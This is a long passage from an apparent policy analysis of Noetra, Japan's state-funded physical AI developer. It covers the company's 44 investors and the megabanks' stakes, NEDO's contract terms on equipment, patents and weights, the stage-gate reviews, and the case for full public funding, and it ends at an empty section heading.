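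Existing records often need a lot of work too. The Nomura Research Institute found in *製造業におけるデータ品質改善に関する調査* (2022) that Japanese manufacturers' past success with shop-floor improvement had left them with systems fitted too closely to existing practice. According to METI's 2026 manufacturing white paper, companies often aim their digital projects at single processes and lack the money or staff to go further. Two plants may record the same fault under different names and at different intervals. Before a model can learn from both, someone has to match the names, align the timestamps and link each reading to what happened to the product.

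Companies also have good reasons to keep their data to themselves. Fanuc and Yaskawa compete in robots and both own part of Noetra. Suppose one investor's factory records made the model worth ¥1 billion more to the 44 investors combined, shared equally. The contributor and its closest rival would each gain about ¥23 million, but only the contributor would bear the risk of a leak. Some developers see data as a product. One of the thirteen robot projects, ugo, plans to sell its assembly data as well as return results to AIRoA.

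The table shows the terms companies offer even when the state pays much of the cost. SB Intuitions will publish data from mock-ups but keep sensitive information from real production lines. XNOVA will release at most a third of its hours. No comparable commitment from Noetra's investors is publicly known. The joint release from Noetra and its lead investors describes their role as investment and collaboration, and FANUC's *Investment in Noetra Corp* (2026) announces a stake in the company. Private agreements may exist, and a shareholder that wants the model to work in its own factories has some incentive to contribute data.

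It is also uncertain how much a general model would improve with factory data. The robot experiments above support collecting varied demonstrations, but they offer little evidence about vibration logs from a particular press. There appears to be no published test in which adding Japanese factory data improved a large general model. Domae's six-hour example suggests that a company's data may be most valuable when the company adapts a finished model to its own work. The company can do that privately, and NEDO treated company-specific models and data as separate from the general model in its May briefing.

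Noetra could ask its shareholders for less and still benefit. They could provide test tasks from their factories but keep the training data private, release records of discontinued products, or let Noetra record in mock-ups of their production lines. Paying companies according to their data's measured effect on the model would give them a better reason to contribute than a general appeal to the national interest.

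### Rules on protecting data

NEDO's basic plan justifies a domestic model partly by the need to protect data from Japanese workplaces. To that end, the call for proposals requires measures to prevent technology leaks, including at research partners, and applies NEDO's general data-management policy. The selection criteria don't specify the country in which Noetra must store its training data. Export-control law also requires a government permit to give certain technical information to foreign researchers. This could affect AIST's part of the project, where professors at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States lead two of the five research areas.

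The rules for the thirteen robot projects are more concrete. Developers that use foreign-made robots must explain how they will prevent data leaks. NEDO's examples of safeguards include a closed network, firewalls and searching the robots for hidden radio transmitters. In one example, NEDO recommends that developers repair foreign robots themselves and scrap any they can't repair.

The contract terms for Noetra's part of the project give NEDO copyright in databases created through the commissioned work. A company that lends Noetra existing records would need its own agreement on who may see them, how long Noetra may keep them and whether NEDO receives a copy.

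Keeping the records in Japan doesn't fully protect them either. NEDO's project summary commits Noetra and AIST to releasing trained weights within Japan during the project, and large models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A competitor with the weights could try to extract a shareholder's information without seeing the original files. Noetra can reduce the risk by removing identifying details and duplicates before training and testing for such leaks before each release.

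## What the companies and the three megabanks contribute

The private investors' clearest contribution to Noetra is people. They have also bought shares, but the joint July release and the main press reports don't give the company's paid-in capital or the yen value of any stake. These sources also don't mention any loans to Noetra or firm orders for its model.

### Five kinds of backing

Okasaka wrote in July 2026 that Noetra has "backing from 44 companies" (*Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan, CEO says*). Backing can take several forms. A company can buy shares, which gives Noetra money to keep in exchange for votes and a claim on future profits. It can lend money, which Noetra would have to repay with interest even if the model failed. It can second engineers, who work at Noetra but remain its employees. It can also supply data or equipment, or promise to buy the finished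 product. Such a promise brings in no money at first, but it can persuade a bank to lend.

| Kind of backing | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Share capital | 44 investors, with four stakes above 10% in April | Total capital, yen amounts and current stakes |
| Loans | None in the July release | Whether any bank has lent privately |
| Seconded engineers | They form the core of the research organisation | How many, for how long and who pays them |
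| Data or equipment | SoftBank has promised computing, and press reports expect factory-floor input from Honda | Quantities, prices and conditions |
| Promise to buy | Press reports expect Honda to be an early user | Any order or minimum purchase |

Before Noetra existed, the newspaper Yomiuri reported that SoftBank would invest ¥2 trillion in data centres, according to The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project*. Headlines about a "3 trillion yen" project added this to the roughly ¥1 trillion expected from the government. But SoftBank would own the data centres and could rent them to anyone. Noetra benefits only from the capacity it gets, and it may have to pay for that.

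Honda's role is also uncertain. DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China*, which relays Nikkei Asia, describes Honda as an expected early user. That would give Noetra a demanding test, but it isn't a purchase. It is unclear what Honda would buy, because NEDO's project summary commits Noetra to releasing the trained weights within Japan during the project. Noetra could still charge for running the model, adapting it or fixing problems.

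### From nine companies to 44

In April, The Decoder named eight companies alongside SoftBank: NEC, Honda, Sony, Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and the three megabanks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho).

Around the time of its selection, Noetra was seeking other Japanese AI developers and about 40 companies from industries such as cars, logistics and finance, Asia Times reported. By July it had 44 investors, close to that goal. The release names 42 of them, including 33 that were not among the nine in The Decoder's report.

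| Business | Companies added by July | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and machine tools | Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, DMG Mori, Okuma, Yamazaki Mazak | Machines to test the model on, and a route to factories that already use them |
| Electronics and equipment | Daikin, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Murata, Oki, Omron, Sharp, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba | Sensors, controls and knowledge of many kinds of production |
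| AI and IT | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, Matsuo Institute, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI | Engineers who have trained models |
| Construction, energy and logistics | Daiwa House, Kajima, JERA, SG Holdings | Test sites outside factories |
| Materials, medicines and printing | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, JFE Steel, Toppan | Experience of chemical and continuous processes |
| Insurance | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life | Capital, office work to automate and possibly insurance for robots |

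The last column is inferred from each company's business, because the release doesn't assign tasks to the newcomers. The robot and machine-tool makers are probably the most valuable addition. Without them, Noetra would have had a carmaker and two steelmakers as its main industrial users, but few companies that build the machines a physical AI model would control.

Toyota and the telecoms group NTT, which develops its own language models, are not on the list, but either could be one of the two unnamed investors. Toyota has another route to similar technology through its joint research on physical AI with Preferred Networks. The two companies plan to test robots after Preferred Networks launches its next AI processor in 2027, according to Asia Times.

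### What a stake of more than 10% reveals

The four lead companies each held more than 10% of the company in April, according to Jiji Press, so together they held more than 40%. If all the shares carry votes, that was enough to block major decisions such as a merger or a change to the articles of incorporation, which need a two-thirds majority under Japanese company law. The four could not necessarily appoint the directors, which takes more than half of the votes cast.

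The table shows four ways of dividing the shares among 44 investors, all consistent with Jiji's report. SoftBank has a majority only in the last one.

| Lead companies' stakes | Left for the other 40 | Average for each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% each | 59.6% | 1.5% |
| 15% each | 40% | 1.0% |
| 20% each | 20% | 0.5% |
| SoftBank 51%, the other three 11% each | 16% | 0.4% |

The stakes may also have changed. If Noetra issued new shares to the companies that joined later, existing shareholders who didn't buy more now own a smaller percentage. For example, a founder with 11% in April would own 9.2% if the new shares increased the total by a fifth.

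A stake of "more than 10%" in Noetra doesn't show how much its holder paid. For comparison, Rapidus, a state-backed company that plans to make advanced chips, started in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion from eight companies. Seven of them, including Sony, NEC and SoftBank, each paid ¥1 billion for a stake of nearly 14%. In early 2026, 32 companies put in about ¥168 billion more. If Noetra's shareholders had paid as much in total as Rapidus' founders, their money would equal about 2% of the ¥387.3 billion that the state has allotted to Noetra this fiscal year. If they had paid as much as the 2026 group, it would equal 43%.

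Outsiders can narrow the range using Japan's commercial register, which records every company's stated capital. Anyone can order an extract for a small fee. A company must record at least half of what shareholders pay as stated capital and may put the rest into a reserve, so a registered figure of ¥10 billion could mean that investors paid up to ¥20 billion. The register doesn't list shareholders, but larger stakes may appear in the investors' own annual reports, because companies normally report a holding of 20% or more as an affiliate.

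### Engineers on loan

The loaned engineers Noetra described in July give it experienced staff immediately. Hiring 100 specialists one by one would be slow, and many of the best candidates already work for the shareholders.

The seconded engineers are a small contribution in money terms. If each costs ¥20 million a year in salary and overheads, 100 of them cost ¥2 billion, about 0.5% of this year's state funding. It is also uncertain whether their home companies bear that cost. If Noetra reimburses the companies, they contribute scarce skills but no money.

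Losing an engineer can cost a company much more than the salary, though, especially if it is developing its own model. Sakana AI is building one from scratch, called Sawara, with a smaller version planned for 2027 and a larger one later, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release*. Preferred Networks released its latest commercial model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, in June 2026. Both have to decide whether their best people work on the shared model or their own. A company in that position has a reason to send junior staff, or to recall good engineers when its own project needs them.

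Seconded staff also bring knowledge back to their employers. An engineer who has spent two years on a large training run knows which designs failed and how to recover from faults, little of which can be learned from the finished weights. For NEC or Fujitsu, which sell AI systems to other companies, that knowledge may be worth more than the shares.

Okasaka reported that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, was still an executive at SoftBank in July. Holding both positions makes it easier for him to get SoftBank's engineers and machines, and it also gives the other 43 investors a reason to want independent directors.

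Japan has organised research this way before. From 1976 to 1980, a government-backed project on very large-scale integrated circuits put about 100 researchers from five competing companies in a joint laboratory. The five were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, all of which are now on Noetra's list. The companies paid more than half of the project's total cost of about ¥70 billion and did most of the work in their own laboratories. They were also the manufacturers that would use the results, whereas many of Noetra's investors have never trained a large model.

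### The megabanks

Japanese law keeps the banks' stakes small. Under the Banking Act, a bank and its subsidiaries together normally may not hold more than 5% of the voting rights in an ordinary Japanese company. The Antimonopoly Act sets a separate 5% limit for banks. The rules are meant to protect depositors from the risks of other businesses and to stop banks from dominating the companies they lend to.

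The 5% limit applies here because the July release lists MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank rather than their holding companies. The three banks can therefore hold at most 15% of the votes between them. A bank holding company and its subsidiaries can together own up to 15%, and insurers can own up to 10%. When Rapidus was founded, MUFG Bank paid ¥300 million while the other investors paid ¥1 billion each, which kept the bank's share at about 4%.

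The limits have exceptions, including for certain start-ups and companies in financial rescue, but banks often have to use a specialised investment subsidiary to qualify. The limits apply to votes, so a bank could in principle invest more by buying non-voting shares. Nothing in the July release suggests that the megabanks have used an exception or bought non-voting shares.

A stake of a few percent still has some uses for a lender. Shareholders with at least 3% of the votes can generally ask to inspect a company's accounting records. A bank could require similar information as a condition of a loan, but a shareholding lets it follow the company for years before deciding whether to lend. The bank also meets the other investors, many of which will need to finance robots if the model works. The government wants 10 million robots by 2040, which would cost ¥20 trillion at an assumed ¥2 million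 each. Financing even a small share of them would matter far more to a megabank than dividends from Noetra.

Lending to Noetra itself would be difficult to justify at this stage. The company has no released model to earn money from, and the chips it plans to buy will lose value quickly, which makes them poor collateral. A bank would probably want a guarantee or long-term contracts with paying customers. A 2025 law allows a government-affiliated agency to guarantee bank loans to Rapidus, but the July release describes nothing comparable for Noetra.

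Loans to SoftBank Group are separate from Noetra's funding. In April 2025 the group said it would borrow from Mizuho and other banks to finance its first $10 billion payment to OpenAI. SoftBank Group has to repay that money whatever happens to Noetra, and none of it pays for Noetra's work. Any loan to SoftBank Corp. for data centres might increase the computing available in Japan, but SoftBank Corp., not Noetra, would owe the debt and own the buildings.

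The banks may also get to use Noetra's work before the manufacturers do. The first model on the roadmap is for Japanese text and reasoning, which suits loan applications and compliance checks better than welding. Tamba told Okasaka that companies would be able to manage their data themselves, which would appeal to a bank that doesn't want customer records on a foreign provider's servers. But other models also offer this control. Sakana AI says its smaller Sawara model is intended for customers' own premises, and open models already run there.

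### Why manufacturers would pay for a shared model

Noetra's investors have good reasons to want better robots. Japan faces a projected shortage of 11 million workers by 2040, according to DIGITIMES Asia. Chinese competitors are also moving into more advanced products in one industry after another, and Asia Times argues that Japanese companies must not fall behind them in physical AI.

Tamba also told Asia Times that a production line controlled by a foreign model could stop if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the model's use. As with data privacy, the risk is much smaller for an open model that the company has already downloaded.

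The four lead companies have more specific plans. Sony's president, Hiroki Totoki, wants to apply what the company learns to entertainment and to semiconductors for physical AI. In April, SiliconANGLE reported a somewhat different emphasis, on robotics and gaming hardware. NEC intends to build specialised models on Noetra's. It can profit even if the underlying model is free, because customers will still pay for installation and adaptation. Honda names mobility and robotics as its areas of interest.

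Profits from Noetra are unlikely to be investors' main reason for buying in. DIGITIMES Asia gives a forecast of $6.76 billion for Japan's physical AI market in 2035, up from about $307 million in 2025. If Noetra took 5% of the 2035 market and kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, it would earn about ¥5.5 billion a year at July's exchange rate. The owner of a 1% stake would be entitled to ¥55 million of that, a small sum next to Nippon Steel's annual sales of more than ¥8 trillion.

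These reasons explain why a steelmaker or carmaker would want the model, but not why it would pay for it, since competitors in Japan can use the released weights without buying shares. According to NEDO's project summary, research findings will also be published quickly, and efforts to spread the results will continue after the project ends. The state is contributing so much that one minority investor's money would hardly affect whether the model gets built. A company that considers only its own costs might therefore do best to wait.

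An investor would argue that early access and influence are worth the price. For example, a manufacturer might pay ¥500 million for its shares and spend another ¥160 million lending two engineers for four years. If the model would save it ¥1 billion a year and joining lets it start a year earlier, the expected savings cover the ¥660 million total as long as the project has at least a 66% chance of success, even if the shares turn out to be worthless. If joining gains it only three months, the savings are at most ¥250 million and the investment loses money.

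The head start is therefore crucial, but the July release doesn't promise investors one. They would have to get it through their engineers, who can prepare a factory for the model while it is still in development. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to get better at using other people's discoveries. On that view, a company that waits for the free weights may take a year or more to learn what the seconded engineers already know. A shareholder that sends money but no engineers gets much less of this head start.

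Shareholders also have unequal influence. A 1% shareholder cannot decide much by voting, but its engineers might persuade Noetra to support a certain type of sensor or include steel inspection in its tests, which could make the model much more useful to one industry than to another. The four lead companies have the votes and probably most of the staff.

For the smaller shareholders, part of the return may be goodwill from METI, which also subsidises the steelmakers' move to lower-carbon furnaces. There is no evidence that METI pressed them to invest in Noetra, but a modest stake is an inexpensive way to show support for a project the ministry cares about. The stake also keeps them close to the project if the technology works better than expected.

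Past Japanese consortia give some support to the idea that members gain from joining. In a 2002 study of government-sponsored research consortia in Japan, Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found that consortia worked best when they concentrated on basic research and their members didn't compete closely in the same markets. Noetra's general model fits the first condition reasonably well. The second is harder to meet because Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, which are all in the group, all sell industrial robots. All three would benefit from a model that understands objects and space, but each will want to keep to itself the final step of making its own robots move well.

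## What the government pays for, owns and can stop

The Japanese state pays for almost all of Noetra's work. The programme's first-year budget is ¥387.3 billion, while the 44 private investors have so far put in about ¥1 billion (孙墨, 2026, *日本投资“AI国家队”成本激增，日媒：将直接加重国库负担*, a Global Times article relaying Nikkei Asia). In return, NEDO will own most of what the money buys, and it can cut or end the project every year. The often-quoted ¥1 trillion is a ceiling, and most of it hasn't been budgeted yet.

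### The total, the budget and the contract

| Amount | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About ¥1 trillion | Expected maximum over five years | Announced, but parliament votes on the money year by year |
| ¥387.3 billion | Budget for the whole programme in fiscal 2026 | Approved |
| ¥383.4 billion | The most that one proposal could request for fiscal 2026 | A limit in NEDO's call for proposals |
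| Not published | The contracts with Noetra and AIST | NEDO planned to sign in late August |

Headlines often present the ¥1 trillion ceiling as a commitment. The title of News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* does this, but the article says "as much as" ¥1 trillion. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) adds that funding after the first year depends on progress. The applicants proposed their own five-year total, which NEDO's call for proposals treats as provisional. If the ceiling holds, ¥612.7 billion remains for the last four years, or about ¥153 billion a year. Nikkei Asia's November report put the expected cost at ¥1.8 trillion, but there appears to be no public decision to raise the ceiling.

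The fiscal 2026 money is much more certain. Parliament passed that year's budget on 7 April 2026, according to *2026年度の気候・エネルギー予算* (Yamazaki, 2026). NEDO had opened its call for applications two weeks earlier, warning that the terms could change with the budget.

The budget is ¥3.9 billion larger than the limit for a proposal. Part of the difference probably pays for a separate contract, worth up to ¥2.8 billion, to study AI trends and help run the project's reviews. NEDO's specification has that work continuing until March 2028, so some of the cost may fall in fiscal 2027. The rest could be NEDO's own running costs, but no public document confirms either guess. The figure of ¥378.299 billion that appears once in METI's evaluation plan of April 2026 is almost certainly a misprint for ¥387.299 billion, which rounds to the amount METI gives everywhere else.

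NEDO's June selection list names Noetra and AIST as planned contractors, and NEDO reserved the right to reduce the budget or change the research before signing a contract. The limit of ¥383.4 billion covered the whole proposal, including AIST's research, so Noetra's share must be smaller. There appears to be no public confirmation that NEDO signed on schedule. In its call for proposals, NEDO told applicants that it may disclose contract amounts in response to outside inquiries.

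### Climate bonds as the source of the money

The money comes from the Energy Special Account, a part of the national budget kept separate from general spending. METI's spending request for fiscal 2026 shows a section of that account for advanced semiconductors and AI. METI's December 2025 budget outline also lists Noetra's programme among the measures that GX (green transformation) Economy Transition Bonds pay for. The government plans to issue about ¥20 trillion of these bonds over ten years and repay them with charges on carbon emissions.

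This is why applicants to build an AI model had to set a target for cutting carbon dioxide through the project and arrange to measure the result. It also gives NEDO a reason to emphasise electricity use in its case for a domestic model.

METI's evidence for the climate benefit is weak. Its evaluation plan sets a goal of contributing to a cut of about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. METI reached that number by multiplying Japan's emissions from industry, transport and buildings by International Energy Agency estimates of how much AI could reduce emissions in each sector. The calculation covers AI in general, so companies could achieve the same reductions with foreign models. Noetra's facility would cause roughly half a million tonnes of emissions a year if it ran at full power on average Japanese electricity, which is far less than 60 million tonnes but much easier to attribute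 to Noetra.

### The request for fiscal 2027

METI planned to request ¥7.73 trillion for fiscal 2027, about two and a half times its previous initial budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). Of this, ¥4.5 trillion is in a new category with no preset ceiling, for investments including AI and semiconductors. The report gives no separate amount for Noetra's programme.

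METI's initial budget for fiscal 2026 was ¥3.07 trillion, which it planned to spend alongside a supplementary budget of about ¥2.7 trillion. The new request is about a third higher than the two combined. Comparing it with the initial budget alone overstates the increase, because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets and METI therefore included spending that it would normally have requested later.

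A category without a ceiling makes it easier for METI to ask for more than ¥153 billion for Noetra. The finance ministry can still reduce the request, and parliament has to approve it.

### What NEDO pays for

Legally, the funding is for commissioned research, which the state buys from Noetra and AIST. The GENIAC robot projects, by contrast, receive subsidies towards the companies' own work. *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), which carries a Jiji report, describes the Noetra and AIST funding as "aid".

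| | Commissioned research for Noetra | Subsidies for the GENIAC robot projects |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible costs the state pays | All, plus overhead | Half for large companies, two thirds for small ones |
| Usual owner of expensive equipment | NEDO | The company, with limits on selling it |
| Usual owner of inventions | NEDO, for the development work | The company |

NEDO's special contract terms for the development work let Noetra charge for buying or renting machines, constructing buildings, using outside computers, the electricity that runs its equipment, and engineers' time. NEDO normally uses a standard pay table but can accept actual pay for people who earn more than the table covers, which should help Noetra compete for senior staff.

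On top of these costs, NEDO normally pays 10% for general management overhead. Some small companies get 20%, but NEDO excludes those it treats as large, probably including Noetra because of its owners. The 10% applies to equipment as well as salaries. If Noetra spent ¥300 billion on chips and buildings, it could receive another ¥30 billion for overhead, about 30 times the private capital Nikkei Asia reported. A purchase that costs ten times as much doesn't cost ten times as much to manage, so a lower rate for GPUs would be reasonable. The terms allow a lower rate, but there is no public sign of whether NEDO asked for one.

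Noetra can bill NEDO for outside computing at the contract price. The cost rules have no separate provision for purchases from a shareholder, although other NEDO rules may. If SoftBank, a shareholder, rents GPUs to Noetra, NEDO would pay for any overcharging, so it has good reason to check the price against other offers.

It is unclear how Noetra could spend the first year's money by March 2027. Construction of its facility doesn't begin until April 2027, and renting 4,000 recent GPUs around the clock from September to March would cost only about ¥10 billion at an assumed ¥500 per GPU per hour. In an August article, IDC suggested that most of the first-year money is for infrastructure, which would make sense if Noetra pays for chips well before delivery. NEDO could also let Noetra spend some of the money in fiscal 2027, since the first contract covers both years.

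### Who owns the machines

NEDO owns any equipment that a contractor buys with the commissioned money if it costs at least ¥500,000 and has a legal useful life of a year or more. AIST, as a public institute, normally keeps the equipment it buys. Every modern data-centre GPU costs far more than ¥500,000, so NEDO would own the chips in Noetra's facility if Noetra bought them under the contract. Noetra would place the order, but the state would pay for the chips and own them, which may be why press reports differ on whether the government or Noetra is buying them.

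The arrangement protects the public if Noetra fails, because NEDO could let another developer use the machines. It also prevents Noetra from using them as security for a loan. If Noetra rents GPUs instead, the provider keeps them and NEDO ends up with no hardware.

NEDO and its contractors are to agree during the project on what happens to the equipment afterwards. If the facility opens on time, its chips will have run for less than three years by March 2031. They should still be useful for running models, so Noetra will probably want to buy or lease them. The price matters to competitors because a cheap sale would give Noetra a subsidised computing business.

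### Who owns the inventions

Japan usually lets companies keep the inventions they make in state-commissioned research, under a rule modelled on the American Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO has excluded Noetra's development work from that rule because it wants many Japanese companies to use the model as shared infrastructure. The rule still applies to the research that AIST leads, under separate contract terms.

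For a patent from the development work, the process is:

1. Noetra applies for the patent in its own name. NEDO covers the application costs and contributes to the inventor's compensation.
2. Before the patent is registered, the inventor or the inventor's employer can apply to NEDO for a priority right to use it. They can also nominate someone else.
3. After registration, Noetra transfers the patent to NEDO for free.
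4. NEDO grants the priority right if the planned use would benefit the economy and the applicant has the skills and money to carry it out.
5. For up to five years, NEDO licenses the patent to nobody else, apart from anyone who already has a licence. It can extend the period if the holder needs longer to recover an investment.

The contract terms define this "priority" right as exclusive, so a company could be the only new user of a publicly funded training method for five years, despite NEDO's aim of wide use. NEDO can refuse an application or shorten the period if it gives reasons. It would make sense for NEDO to refuse when other developers need the invention to run or adapt the model, and to be more generous with something like a gripping technique that one company must spend heavily to commercialise.

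Noetra's use of loaned staff makes it harder to tell who may apply. SoftBank, for example, might qualify as the employer of an engineer it has lent to Noetra. The terms let a contractor settle this through an agreement with its members, but Noetra hasn't published one. The four lead companies probably supply most of the engineers, so without such an agreement they could also get most of the exclusive rights.

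### Who can use the trained model

The special terms don't mention trained weights. They give NEDO the copyright in software, databases, manuals and works meant for licensing to others, and any know-how it designates. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled in Japan, since training produces them automatically. NEDO's intention is clear enough from its call for proposals, but the signed contract should state who controls the weights if Noetra is sold or closes.

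Noetra and AIST have committed to releasing the weights within Japan during the project, and METI's target is at least one model each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. The first release is therefore due by 31 March 2027, when fiscal 2026 ends. Noetra's July announcement contains no commitment this firm. According to the Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, the two plan to release an improved version each year.

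Limiting a release to Japan will be awkward. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, and neither Noetra nor NEDO can take back files that have spread. Many of Noetra's investors also have factories abroad, and a Japanese carmaker would want to use the same inspection model in Thailand as in Aichi. Noetra could verify users and let Japanese companies use the model in their foreign subsidiaries, but it doesn't appear to have published a licence yet.

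### The reviews and how the state could stop the project

METI plans a short check-in every quarter and a fuller stage-gate review after each half-year. One review is for approving the request for next year's budget, and the next is for approving the payment. NEDO's documents describe the stage gate as yearly, probably because the two reviews together decide one year's funding. Reviewers can change the goals, adjust the budget or end the work. METI intends to publish the results without confidential details.

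There was little to examine in the first round. METI was already preparing its fiscal 2027 request on 20 August, before NEDO planned to sign the contract, so Noetra's results can't have justified the request. The payment review before April 2027 will therefore be the first real test. As of early December, no review results appear to be public.

How strict the reviews are will depend on the targets, several of which METI left open in its April evaluation plan:

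| Target | Deadline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for the model | Fiscal 2026 and 2028 | METI left the required scores to later committees |
| 30 papers at major conferences, then 60 | Fiscal 2026 and 2028 | Papers don't show that the model is useful |
| At least one released model a year | Fiscal 2026 to 2030 | A poor model would count |
| Use by 80% of state-supported Japanese companies working on physical AI | Fiscal 2030 | The state can influence the companies it supports |
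| Over 30% of the world market for AI robots, or about ¥20 trillion | 2040 | Depends on much more than Noetra |

The 80% target is less demanding than it looks because it covers only companies that receive state support. It also counts companies that only use synthetic data from Noetra's model to train their own. A better test would be how many companies choose Noetra's model over a free foreign one when their funding doesn't depend on the choice. METI also plans to track private investment in the project but has set no target for it.

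Under the separate contract of up to ¥2.8 billion, NEDO wants the contractor to recommend changes to the development plan, help write the review criteria and collect evidence on progress. The contractor will also promote the project abroad through a website and events. Giving the promotion to someone else would be safer, because an organisation that has advertised a project will find it harder to report that the project is failing.

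The most important decision comes in March 2028, when the first contract ends. Noetra's facility is due to open three months later, so the reviewers will have to judge models that Noetra trained on other companies' machines. If the state has spent the first year's budget and another ¥153 billion by the March decision, it will have used 54% of the ¥1 trillion.

Stopping at that point would leave a nearly finished data centre with no contract to pay for running it. Noetra and its suppliers will know this, which weakens NEDO's threat to stop. The contract's time limit adds pressure, since NEDO normally pays only for costs incurred and paid within the contract period. If some of the chips arrive in April or May 2028, Noetra will need an extension to charge for them.

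NEDO could keep more control by making some decisions before construction starts in April 2027. It could set the benchmark scores Noetra must reach by the end of 2027 and require the shareholders to commit in writing to supplying data. It could also order the chips in batches, which would make a review more useful because NEDO could still cancel half of them before they were installed.

### NEDO's case for paying the full cost

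NEDO's basic plan contains an argument for commissioning the work instead of subsidising part of it. With the concern about supply that NEDO's project summary adds, it has three premises:

1. Physical AI will draw on Japanese industrial data, so Japan needs a domestic model that companies can use while protecting that data.
2. Foreign developers and governments could change the terms on which Japan gets its models, or cut off the supply.
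3. A competitive model needs so many GPUs that no Japanese company could pay for them alone.

NEDO also sees the model as a foundation for Japanese industry in general, which would justify public spending on it. All three premises have some truth, but none alone justifies a project of this size.

### Does industrial data need a domestic model?

A company can adapt a foreign open model without sending its data abroad, as Asilla plans to do with Qwen3.5. Some of Noetra's shareholders are already doing this. IDC reports that in the week Noetra and Nvidia announced the planned computing facility, Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and others committed to building on Cosmos and Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's open models for robots.

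The government's argument for pooling data is stronger. If each company adapts a foreign model privately, the lessons from one factory never reach another. A shared model could learn from all of them, but whoever trains it has to receive the data, and a Japanese manufacturer is unlikely to send its production records to OpenAI or Alibaba. Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), slides for a working group on AI and semiconductors, describes competition in AI as shifting from the scale of web data towards making good use of workplace data.

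That argument works only if the companies hand over their data, which IDC regards as the deciding factor for the whole project. IDC also warns that 44 investors with different priorities could leave the model "optimal for no one". If workplace data now matters more than scale, it is odd to commit the money for GPUs before securing the data. Processing video takes a lot of computing, but NEDO could tie the number of chips to the amount of data the companies have agreed to provide.

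### Could foreign suppliers cut Japan off?

A cut-off would mainly affect online services, because a supplier can't delete a model that Japanese companies have already downloaded. METI first aims to match the open models those companies already use, so at that stage the state will be paying for a substitute for free models.

Japan could lose access to later versions of the models it downloads, because developers may stop releasing their best models or a government may restrict them. A downloaded model would keep working but gradually fall behind. Japan would then need people who can train a replacement, and they are hard to find quickly if nobody in the country has been doing the work. This is a good reason to maintain a capable domestic team.

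Funding Noetra's model is a form of insurance against Japan losing access to new foreign models. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that happening over ten years, and the model would prevent half of the damage. Spending ¥1 trillion would break even if the damage came to ¥10 trillion, or about 1.6% of Japan's annual economic output. A loss that large isn't absurd for a country with a large manufacturing sector. But if a smaller team could prevent the same share of the damage for ¥200 billion, by continuing to train the last open models available, the break-even figure would be only ¥2 trillion.

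NEDO seems to prefer models built from scratch. Its selection criteria included whether the applicants' engineers had enough experience building models this way, although the call doesn't forbid starting from someone else's weights. Building from scratch gives Noetra control over the training data and design, and practice in every stage of the work. The extra computing is manageable for a mixture-of-experts model, since SoftBank's B200 cluster could finish the main training run for a model like Kimi K2 in 11 days. Noetra could therefore build its own model, adapt a foreign one, and compare the results. If the adapted model were clearly better, Noetra could release it while its engineers continued to improve their own.

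### Dependence on Nvidia

Building a domestic model doesn't remove the dependence on foreign suppliers, because every planned GPU comes from Nvidia. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and could extend its controls to other countries. Japan, a close ally, has had favourable treatment so far. A framework that Washington announced in January 2025 and withdrew that May put Japan in the group with the fewest restrictions. NEDO writes in its basic plan that foreign trade controls could decide whether a market for general-purpose models exists, and the same risk applies to the chips the project relies on.

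Depending on a chip supplier is still safer than depending on an online model. A GPU that is already in a Japanese data centre keeps working after an export ban, although repairs and software updates may become difficult. Noetra is most exposed before its chips arrive, and again when it needs to replace them in the 2030s. Early delivery and a stock of spare parts would reduce the risk. Software that can also run on other companies' chips would help too, but writing it takes engineers' time and it may run more slowly.

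IDC describes the arrangement as between independence and subordination, with Nvidia controlling the hardware and Japan seeking to own the data and the resulting models. It adds that using Nvidia's technology could deepen Japan's dependence. The shareholders' commitment to Nvidia's robot models makes deeper dependence more likely. If their engineers get used to Nvidia's models as well as its chips, Noetra's model will have to be noticeably better for them to switch.

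### Could Japanese companies pay for it themselves?

Noetra has 44 investors, so no company has to pay alone. SoftBank has set aside ¥1.0 trillion for strategic investments over three years, though it has other uses for the money. If each investor contributed ¥1 billion a year for five years, which many could afford, they would raise ¥220 billion, more than a fifth of the programme's ceiling. Their reported total investment of ¥1 billion suggests that they don't expect a larger one to pay off.

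NEDO would do better to justify its funding by the benefits that investors can't capture. A company that pays for the model has to share it with its competitors, so it will spend less than the model is worth to the country. Economists generally accept this as a reason for the state to fund research. The argument supports paying a large part of the cost, and perhaps nearly all of it in the early years, when the model can't yet earn anything.

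The model's wide release justifies public money, but not necessarily full state funding until 2031. The companies know more than NEDO does about whether the model will help their factories, and asking them to contribute would reveal some of that knowledge. From fiscal 2028, for example, NEDO could require ¥1 of private money, or data of similar value, for every ¥4 it spends. If the companies refused even those terms, reviewers would have good reason to doubt the demand for the model. The drawback is that paying companies would want privileges in return, which could undermine the wide release.

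### Choosing a single winner

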